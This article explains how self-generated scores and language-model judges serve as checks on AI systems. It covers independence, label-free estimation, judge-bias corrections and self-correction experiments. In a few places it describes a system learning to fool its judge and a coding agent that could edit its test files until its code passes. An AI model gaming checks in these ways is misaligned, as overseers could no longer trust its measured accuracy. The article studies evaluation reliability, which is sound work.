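# Self-Generated and Model-Graded Signals as Independent Checks on Learned Systems

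## The signals in question and what makes a check independent

Self-generated and model-graded signals are scores that a machine-learning system's output receives from the system itself or from another system of the same kind. Examples are a chatbot's confidence in its own answer and the mark out of ten that another chatbot gives that answer. Developers use these scores when they lack outside feedback, such as a known correct answer, the results of running a program against tests, a proof checker's output or a measurement. The main attraction is lower cost. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) argues that human labels are too expensive to collect at the scale training now demands, and that they become harder to trust once models match the experts who write them. Whether the cheaper scores can replace human labels depends on what they measure and how closely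 they are tied to the system being tested.

### Where a score enters

A large language model is a program that takes a text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. It produces an answer by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the program to improve a score. In the first stage, pretraining, the model is trained on a vast body of text, and the score at each position depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The text, not the model, determines which token counts as correct.

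A later stage, reinforcement learning, works differently. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes several answers to a question. Each answer receives a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. He and colleagues give the policy that would maximise it:

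new probability of an answer = (reference probability × e^(reward/β)) / Z

Z only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and β is 1, the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one grow by a factor of about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A wrong answer that the scorer accepts gets the same boost as a right one, because the formula has no separate term for whether the answer is correct.

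To test a model, developers freeze it, run it on a benchmark (a fixed list of questions) and report the share of answers that count as correct. Many benchmarks ask for short answers that a program can compare with a key. Open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no key, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied language models as graders, or "judges". A judge can compare two answers, mark a single answer, or mark it using a reference solution. A judge that sees only the question and the answer is reference-free. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest judge in that study, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But the raters were reporting preferences, and people can prefer a false answer.

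Scores are also used in less visible steps, such as selecting training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides an automated development loop into acquiring data, selecting it, optimising the model on it and refining answers at the time of use, with evaluation running throughout. One of its examples of selection is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages whose makers trained a classifier on another model's ratings of educational value and used it to decide which pages to keep. Yang and colleagues call a loop self-improving if it runs without continuous human supervision, and they allow outside verifiers and teacher models inside it, so the term does not specify which kind of signal a loop relies on.

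### Five sources of a score

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. It writes half a page of working and ends with "24", which is correct.

The score that takes the least extra computation comes from the probabilities the model already assigns as it writes. If the model gave "24" a probability of 0.93 when writing it, that number measures its confidence. He et al. list several rewards of this type. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which also favours short answers because each further token shrinks the product. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, from a flat distribution in which every token is equally likely. Both rise as the model becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

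Measuring agreement among samples takes more computing. If the same model answers the question sixteen times, eleven of the responses might give 24 as the final answer. The majority answer then replaces the label, so those eleven get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trains models this way. Voting needs answers that a program can match, so it works for numbers but hardly for essays. Confidence and votes are both self-generated signals, and a training reward that uses only such signals is an internal reward.

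The model can also criticise its own work. The developer shows it the question and its half page of working and asks whether any step is wrong. This signal is model-graded, even though the grader is also the author, because the verdict is new text that a learned model writes after reading the answer. In the more familiar kind of model-graded signal, a different model does the grading.

External feedback comes from the world or from a fixed procedure. For the divisor question, a few lines of code can try every number from 1 to 360 and count those that leave no remainder. Other examples are running software against a set of tests and checking a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. External feedback can still differ from ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, so a faulty program can pass them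 all.

He and colleagues draw one of these lines differently. They count a model's verification of its own solutions as an external reward, alongside compilers and Lean, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. That is true of many tasks, but it concerns only the difficulty of the check, and a learned model can still get an easy check wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2, one of their examples, learns from self-verification outcomes, which are still a model's judgments, unlike the result of a Lean run.

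### Two conditions of independence

A check is independent of a system if its errors are unrelated to the system's errors once the truth is known, and if the system cannot influence the check or the data behind it.

The words "once the truth is known" are needed because good instruments agree most of the time simply by being right. Two thermometers in one room rise and fall together because both track the temperature. Their independence depends on whether the second is more likely than usual to read too high when the first does.

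Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 20% of them. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so 94% of the answers they agree on are correct. If they fail on exactly the same questions, they always agree, and only 80% of those answers are correct, the same as for one model alone. Accuracy can fall almost this low just because some questions are harder than others for both models. Suppose each model independently errs on 80% of a hard quarter of the questions and never errs on the rest. Each is still wrong on 20% overall, but only 83% of the answers they agree on are correct, even if neither copies the other and they share no training data. How strongly the errors of real models coincide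 has to be measured.

Every check reads the answer in some form, and a correct answer should fare better than a wrong one, so the second condition excludes only influences that change the verdict without changing whether the answer is correct, such as a confident tone or an edited test file. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could be misled by the answer it was grading, accepting wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it solved correctly when asked separately. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence of the effect's size today, but they show that a judge without a reference solution can fail the second condition even without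 tampering.

A signal can meet either condition without the other. If the same model solves a problem again in a sealed session, without seeing its first answer, and a program compares the two results, the first answer cannot influence the second. But a model that habitually leaves out 1 and 360 when counting the divisors of 360 will get 22 both times, and the comparison will show no error. Conversely, when a coding agent's program must pass tests written by an engineer, gaps in the tests may be unrelated to the agent's typical mistakes. But if the agent can write to the folder that holds the tests, it can change them until its program passes. Majority votes used as a training reward meet neither condition, because the policy being trained produces all the answers that are counted, and each update changes the answers it produces next.

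### Two judges that are right 90% of the time

Evaluators often summarize a judge by the share of its verdicts that are right, but that figure leaves out most of what a user of the judge needs to know. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and two judges grade the answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of the 800 correct answers | 720 | 800 |
| Accepts, of the 200 wrong answers | 20 | 100 |
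| Right verdicts, of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Correct answers among those accepted | 97.3% | 88.9% |
| Wrong answers among those rejected | 69.2% | 100% |

Both judges are right 90% of the time. Judge A errs on one answer in ten whether or not the system has erred, so its errors are unrelated to the system's. Judge B errs only where the system does, as a judge that shared half of the system's blind spots would. B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 50%, against 10% for A. A judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time here but would carry no information.

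The same result follows from odds. Before grading, the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1. An acceptance multiplies those odds by the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones. That ratio is 9 for Judge A, which raises the odds to 36 to 1, or a probability of 97.3%. For Judge B it is 2, which raises them to 8 to 1, or 88.9%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

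Every answer Judge B rejects is wrong, so a developer looking for faults might well prefer it, while one who wants to certify answers needs Judge A. The 97.3% figure depends on the system being judged as well as on Judge A. If the system is wrong on 80% of the questions, only 69% of the answers A accepts are correct.

Pass rates go astray as well. Judge A passes 74% of the answers and Judge B passes 90%, when the truth is 80%. The distance between a judge's pass rate and the true share of correct answers is the judge–truth gap. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces it to two rates: sensitivity, the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The expected pass rate is

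sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

One judge in that paper has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With those values, the formula gives a pass rate of 48% for a system with a true accuracy of 30%, and 84% for one with a true accuracy of 90%. The judge overstates the accuracy of every system below 75% and understates it for every system above, so differences between systems shrink. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish both rates and not assume without justification that rates measured on one model hold for another. A modest remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models.

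### The newspaper and the fuel gauge

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks the memory by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture could confirm the time only if it could itself be tested for correctness, because justification, on this view, "consists in appealing to something independent". Wittgenstein compares checking the memory this way to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Extra copies can expose a misprint in one copy, but not a reporter's mistake, which appears in all of them. Similarly, voting among a model's samples reduces errors that vary from one sample to the next but keeps those that recur.

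Jonathan Vogel gave the problem its best-known modern form in 2000, in a case described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. A driver named Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge but has never checked it. When the needle points to "F", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each process Roxanne uses is reliable, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified, but hardly anyone thinks it is.

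Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that one fault in Roxanne's procedure is that it is a "no-lose investigation", because she can tell in advance that she will record a match every time and that nothing she records will count against the gauge. A recorded match is certain whether the gauge works or is broken, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing. Similarly, a model's unlabelled outputs provably cannot certify its accuracy by themselves. The usual advice to Roxanne is to use a dipstick as an independent check, but Titelbaum remarks that very little has been said about what "independent" requires there. The two conditions supply at least part of an answer. A dipstick does not share the gauge's float and wiring, and the gauge's needle cannot change the level of the fuel. The gauge could still influence the result if Roxanne read it first and then saw on the dipstick what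 she expected to see.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble arises for reliabilism and for every other theory on which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows the source is reliable. He called this the problem of easy knowledge, because such theories make it too easy to know that a source is reliable. Requiring proof of reliability first leads to a regress, since that proof needs a source whose reliability must also be proved, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) cites James Van Cleve's argument that theories with this requirement seem to lead to wide-ranging scepticism.

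Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, accepted the circularity and described his results as mixed but mostly optimistic. On his account, a reliable source can justify beliefs without prior proof of its reliability, so a track record compiled with its help can justify trust in it, provided that the source is reliable. Alston also recognized that this argument cannot distinguish trustworthy sources from worthless ones, since a crystal-ball gazer can equally claim that if the ball is reliable, its record will show it. Fumerton (2025), in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, is stricter. He holds that an answer is satisfying only if justifying the second-order belief that one's first belief is justified would add nothing to the assurance one already had.

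Alston's permission is of little use to a developer choosing among judges, because the developer's whole task is to tell good judges from bad ones. But his reply does show that nobody has to prove a dipstick or a set of human labels infallible before learning something from it, as long as the result could have counted against the dipstick or the labels.

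## Theory: what can be known with no true labels, and with a few

Roxanne's notebook could not show that her fuel gauge worked, because it would contain the same entries if the gauge were broken. The proofs that a model's outputs alone cannot establish how accurate they are use the same reasoning. Each compares two possible worlds in which the outputs are the same but the correct answers differ. To tell these worlds apart, an evaluator needs either an assumption about how models err or some true labels.

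### Two worlds with the same outputs

Suppose a developer will release a system only if at least 90% of its answers are correct. The developer has a complete record of the questions, the answers, the system's confidence in each, the votes among its samples and a judge's verdicts, but no true labels.

1. In world A, 95% of the answers are correct. In world B, 60% are. The record is the same in both.
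2. The developer's rule for deciding has only the record as its input, so it leads to the same decision in both worlds.
3. Releasing the system is a mistake in world B and holding it back is a mistake in world A, so the rule fails in one of them.
4. Deciding partly by chance does not help. A rule that releases the system with a probability of 70% is wrong 30% of the time in world A and 70% of the time in world B. Whatever the probability, the two error rates add up to 100%.

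Collecting more outputs changes nothing as long as the two worlds agree on those as well.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, prove a version that also covers worlds with nearly the same outputs. They study vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and ask them to list or count the objects in a picture. Suppose the model has left out one object in a picture, and each further request has at most a 1% chance of getting the model to mention it. Over five requests, the chance that the outputs differ from those for a picture without the object is at most 5%. A rule that accepts complete reports 95% of the time therefore accepts the incomplete one at least 90% of the time.

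A model's outputs can still expose an error without labels. In one test by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes in a scene, then stated counts in the same response that added up to 188. A program can detect this mismatch, which proves that at least one of the two totals is wrong but not which one. The researchers knew the list was right because they had generated the scene. In 19 of the 20 scenes where GPT-6.1's list was exact, its stated counts were wrong. A user with labels would therefore soon learn to trust the list, but a user without labels could not prove whether the list or the counts were wrong.

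Whether the argument applies depends on which worlds are possible. If the questions are sums, each has only one correct answer, and an evaluator who can add will rule out world B by working them out, which in effect produces true labels. A judge model that works out the sums also produces true labels to the extent that it gets them right, but its verdicts alone don't show how often it is right.

### The calibration version

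A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The calibration gap at confidence p is

gap(p) = share of correct answers at confidence p − p

and the calibration error is the average size of this gap over the model's answers. A developer who knew that the error was small could take the model's confidence at face value.

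*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) applies the two-world argument to the calibration error. Its theorem assumes that the gap changes by at most L per unit of confidence. Any estimate of the calibration error made without true labels then has a worst-case expected error of at least min(L, 1)/2, which is one half when L is 1 or more.

The proof compares two worlds with identical questions, answers and confidences. The gap is zero at every confidence level in one world and min(L, 1) in the other. A method without labels gives the same estimate V in both. The distances from V to 0 and to min(L, 1) add up to at least min(L, 1), so the estimate is off by at least min(L, 1)/2 in one of the worlds. Access to the model's internal numbers does not help by itself, because both worlds contain the same model.

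An error of one half arises only in an extreme case. The share of correct answers lies between 0 and 1, so it can differ from the model's confidence by 1 only if the model is always right when its confidence is 0, or always wrong when its confidence is 1. A more ordinary model might give 90% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is 0 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.4 if it is right half the time. An estimate made without labels can't distinguish these two cases, so it misses by at least 0.2 in one of them.

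Wang calls the theorem a worst-case bound. It limits what a method can guarantee across every case the assumptions allow, but it doesn't determine how confidence behaves in the cases developers usually meet. In Wang's own measurements on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three models rose with their confidence, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. So a user could have separated likely right answers from likely wrong ones fairly well, even without knowing whether answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time.

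The paper also claims that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration", but its data don't support so strong a claim. The correlation between confidence and the size of the gap ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 on MMLU and was statistically significant for only one of the three models. When a correlation of 0.39 fails a significance test, the most likely reason is a small number of data points. Wang also extends the theorem to judges of any capability, but the extension holds only because the theorem allows for worlds in which a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The bound doesn't apply to an evaluator with good reason to rule out those worlds, but that reason must come from something other than the verdicts.

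### Estimating accuracy from agreement

One assumption that excludes enough worlds is that several models err independently of one another. Take three classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. Half of the true answers are "yes", each classifier is as accurate on the "yes" questions as on the "no" questions, and their errors are unrelated. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and for each classifier let

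c = 2 × accuracy − 1

This is the average product of the classifier's output and the true answer. It is 1 for a classifier that is always right, 0 for one that guesses by coin toss, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

The true answer times itself is always 1, so the product of two classifiers' outputs on the same question equals (first output × truth) × (second output × truth). When their errors are unrelated, the average of this product is the product of the averages, c₁ × c₂. Since every classifier outputs "yes" half the time, this average is also the correlation between the two classifiers, which an evaluator can compute without any labels.

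Three classifiers give three correlations and three unknowns. Suppose the first classifier's correlation with each of the others is 0.48, and the other two have a correlation of 0.36. Then

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.48) / 0.36 = 0.64

so c₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The others have a c of 0.6 and are right 80% of the time. The evaluator needed only the rates of agreement, which are 74%, 74% and 68%.

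The two-world argument still applies in part. Reversing the sign of every c leaves all the products unchanged, so the same votes could come from classifiers that are right 10%, 20% and 20% of the time. The evaluator must therefore also assume that most of the classifiers do better than chance.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact solution to the problem of estimating classifiers' accuracy without true labels, which it says Dawid and Skene raised in 1979. The solution doesn't require the two classes to be equally common, or a classifier to be equally accurate on both. Three classifiers that each vote "yes" or "no" can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so they give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: the share of questions whose true answer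 is "yes", and the accuracy of each classifier on each kind of question. The equations have two solutions, the true one and the same one with "yes" and "no" swapped.

The method depends on the models' errors being unrelated. Three identical copies of one model agree on every question, so all the correlations are 1 and the method estimates each copy's accuracy at 100%, whatever its true accuracy. Much milder dependence also distorts the estimate. For example, three models might err only on the same hard quarter of the questions, each getting 80% of those wrong independently of the others. Each model is then 80% accurate overall, but any two agree on 92% of all questions, which gives a correlation of 0.84 and an estimated accuracy of 96%. Counting votes more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because three models that were 96% accurate, with unrelated errors, would produce each pattern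 of votes just as often as these models do.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues looked for a way to test the independence assumption without labels. Their formula for the share of "yes" questions contains a square root. The true share in any finite sample is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational result means that the errors were not independent. They note that the test can fail when the classifiers are equally accurate and their errors equally correlated. This is true of the hard-quarter case and nearly true of repeated samples from one model. They also propose comparing the estimates from every group of three among four classifiers. In the hard-quarter case, every group would give the same 96%, so the comparison would not reveal that the errors were dependent.

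They defend the general approach by comparing it with error-correcting codes, which computers use to repair damaged data. Damaged data always have more than one possible original, and the codes work because engineers build hardware in which a few errors are much more likely than many. The comparison is fair, but it depends on that engineering. Nothing guarantees the same pattern of errors in language-model judges, and measurements show that they make some of the same errors as one another.

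An evaluator can also add knowledge about the subject matter. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) worked with classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city", "animal" and "cat". Nothing can be both a city and an animal, and every cat is an animal. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. The method combines such contradictions with the classifiers' rates of agreement, which Platanios and others (2014) had already used to estimate error rates. Using only unlabelled data, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets.

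That is good evidence that the approach can work on real data. The approach gets part of its strength from the logical constraints, which follow from the meanings of the categories and hold however the classifiers behave. Without constraints, Platanios and colleagues face the same mirror-image ambiguity as everyone else, and they resolve it by assuming that most classifiers beat chance.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

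With some true labels, an evaluator can measure a judge's errors instead of making assumptions about them. The standard correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It inverts the formula for a judge's expected pass rate. With s for the judge's sensitivity, f for its false-positive rate and θ for the system's true accuracy, the pass rate p is

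p = f + (s − f)θ

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose experts mark a sample of answers and find that the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the judge accepts 80% of the full set, the true accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 0.77.

Now suppose that the system learns to write more persuasive wrong answers, as training against a judge can teach it to, and that the judge now accepts 60% of them. If the pass rate is still 0.80, the true accuracy is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. The old correction still gives 0.77 because its inputs have not changed. That estimate is 20 points too high, and only new labels on the system's new answers would reveal the error.

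*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proves that the correction stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided that s and f stay the same. They often change, even without any training against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tracks s − f, known as Youden's J, for judges marking answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

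| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. An evaluator who measured the judge on one model and used the result for both would have made a large error. In the harder of the two subjects, using the same correction for both models produced a negative difference between them, with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

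A low J also magnifies noise, because the correction divides by J. At a J of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of about eleven points in the estimated accuracy. In the paper's simulations, when J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction did worse than the uncorrected pass rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction skips the judge's error rates and estimates the judge–truth gap directly. Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In the notation of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, it adds two averages:

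estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (true score − verdict) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 100,000 answers. Experts then label 200 of those answers, drawn at random. The judge passed 160 of the 200, but the experts find 154 of the 200 correct. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 3 percentage points too high, so subtracting 3 points from 80% gives an estimate that 77% of all the answers are correct.

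If the system has learned to fool the judge, the judge might still pass 160 in a fresh sample while the experts find only 114 correct. The estimate then correctly drops to 57%. This requires no assumption about the judge, because the labels measure the gap between the judge and the experts, whatever its cause.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the answers under evaluation, but with them it works however much the judge's error rates have changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels if those rates are stable. Suppose the system's accuracy falls to 50% while the judge still accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The pass rate falls to 62.5%. Rogan–Gladen converts this to the correct 50%, but an old prediction-powered correction of −3 points would give 59.5%.

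The prediction-powered estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. A bad judge makes it noisier, though, sometimes noisier than an average of the labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = average true score on labelled answers + λ × (average verdict on unlabelled answers − average verdict on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the formula, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. When verdicts are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance between verdict and truth divided by the variance of the verdict, so a judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth gets a weight of zero.

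This example uses the judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a system whose true accuracy is 77%. With labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the standard formulas give the following precision.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent number of labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.0 | 200 |
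| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2 | 176 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 333 |
| Tuned version, with the best weight | 2.2 | 376 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than an estimate from the labels alone, because it uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge's error rates, although they also directly show how often the system is right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no scores no standard estimator beats the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

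The same difficulty occurs with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built on people's preferences between two chatbots' answers, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found no judge accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone at the same labelling budget, although stronger judges came closer.

### The factor-two limit

With the table's best method, 200 labels are as useful as 376 without it, a reduction of a little under half. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed, no matter how many verdicts it supplies.

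The result has two parts. In the first, they show that no unbiased estimator does better than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference with its best weight. The factor by which that method multiplies the value of the labels is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the second part, they show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are.

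Their shortest proof of the second part, slightly simplified, goes as follows. Let b be the system's true accuracy, and suppose someone must guess from the judge's verdict whether an answer is correct. There are only four fixed strategies: follow the verdict, reverse it, always guess "correct", or always guess "wrong". If the judge is no more accurate than the system, the best of these is to always guess "correct", which is right with probability b.

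Now let R be the probability that an answer is correct given the verdict, and let the guesser say "correct" with probability R. Such a guess is wrong with probability 2R(1 − R). Guessing at random cannot beat the best fixed strategy, so the average of 2R(1 − R) is at least 1 − b, and the average of R(1 − R) is at least (1 − b)/2. This last average is the variance that remains in the true score once the verdict is known. Without the verdict, the variance is b(1 − b). The fraction that remains is 1 − ρ², and therefore

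1 − ρ² ≥ ((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1/(2b)

The labels gain by a factor of at most 2b, which is never more than 2. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6.

The theorem has several conditions, and relaxing any of them might get around its limit. It covers only unbiased estimators, assumes that the evaluator draws the labelled answers at random, and does not model how the judge's reliability varies from question to question. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge errs at least as often as the system. If the judge's error rate can be as low as a fraction ε of the system's, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 2/ε, so a judge that errs a tenth as often could in principle multiply the effective number of labels by up to 20. The theorem therefore allows large savings in labels on the many tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. The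 original limit still applies to new models that are better than any available judge, where labels are most expensive, and to grading by human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the system.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still not reduce the number of true labels needed. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random. On average, the judge's pass rate equals the system's accuracy, and its verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time. But the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct, so they can't replace any true labels.

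A judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. Model X gets all of those questions right plus another 5% of the total, and model Y gets them right plus another 10%. The judge marks the extra correct answers as errors, so X scores 95% and Y scores 90%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever all the evaluated models are right wherever the judge is. Real models miss some questions the judge gets right, but when Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, graded ten leading models on MMLU in 2024, its grades still changed their ranking considerably.

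Dorner and colleagues computed the correlation between judges' verdicts and the true labels on three benchmarks, then used it to derive the largest possible factor by which the judges could reduce the number of true labels needed.

- On MMLU, the judge's own answer replaced the key. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.
- On MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, GPT-4 stood in for expert raters. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.
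- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison graded the weakest.

Two refinements helped a little. The savings grew when Llama 3.1 405B supplied a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for a somewhat weaker model, Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. Treating each subject separately also raised the factor in most of MMLU's 57 subjects. It exceeded 2 in six of them when Claude graded GPT-4.

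These measurements are from 2024, and current judges might do better on the same material. But the theorem does not depend on how recent the models are, because it compares the judge only with the system it grades.

### When labels are scarce

The best weight λ in the tuned method depends on how closely verdicts follow the truth, and an evaluator has to estimate this from the same few labels that measure the system. Earlier theory guaranteed that the method would never do worse than the labels alone, but only as the number of labels grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens with a finite number n. For scores that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between verdicts and truth is above

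1 / √(n − 2)

To add more information than noise, a judge needs a correlation above 0.24 with 20 labels, or above 0.14 with 50. The judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.68, well above both thresholds. A judge with a correlation of 0.1 would help only if the evaluator had more than 102 labels.

Mani and colleagues show that using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. The standard remedy is to split the labels in half, choose λ on one half, compute the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This removes the bias but raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels. An evaluator therefore has to believe that the judge is good enough before the labels can confirm it, though the required belief is modest.

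Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, deliberately accept some bias, so the factor-two theorem does not apply to their method. They estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and use the labelled answers to set a plausible range for each error rate. The estimated error rates must stay within these ranges, so a few unlucky labels cannot push them to implausible values. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to comparable methods. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately lowered it by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, reductions of 9% and 30% are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more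 labels.

Evaluation is even harder when errors are rare. Wang shows that no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself when the number of labels times the error rate is well below 1. If a system errs once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 500 labeled answers will contain no errors 61% of the time. If the system erred twice as often, the sample would still contain no errors 37% of the time, so finding none hardly distinguishes the two error rates. By the factor-two limit, a judge no more accurate than the system could make those 500 labels as informative as 1,000 at most.

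## Tests on fixed answers: models judging their own work

A model's unlabelled outputs cannot establish its accuracy, but the model might still detect some of its own mistakes. Researchers who know the correct answers can count how many it detects by freezing the model, collecting its answers and having it assess them.

### Second looks with and without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the apparent success of two self-correction methods from that year, RCI and Reflexion, to their use of the correct answers. Both methods used those answers to decide when to stop, so the model retried only its wrong answers and never had the chance to change a right one.

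Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again using the review, for at most two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

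| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Using an answer key to pick out a model's wrong answers for revision can raise its score even if the model has no skill at reviewing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random option it had not yet tried, two rounds would have corrected half of its errors and raised its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

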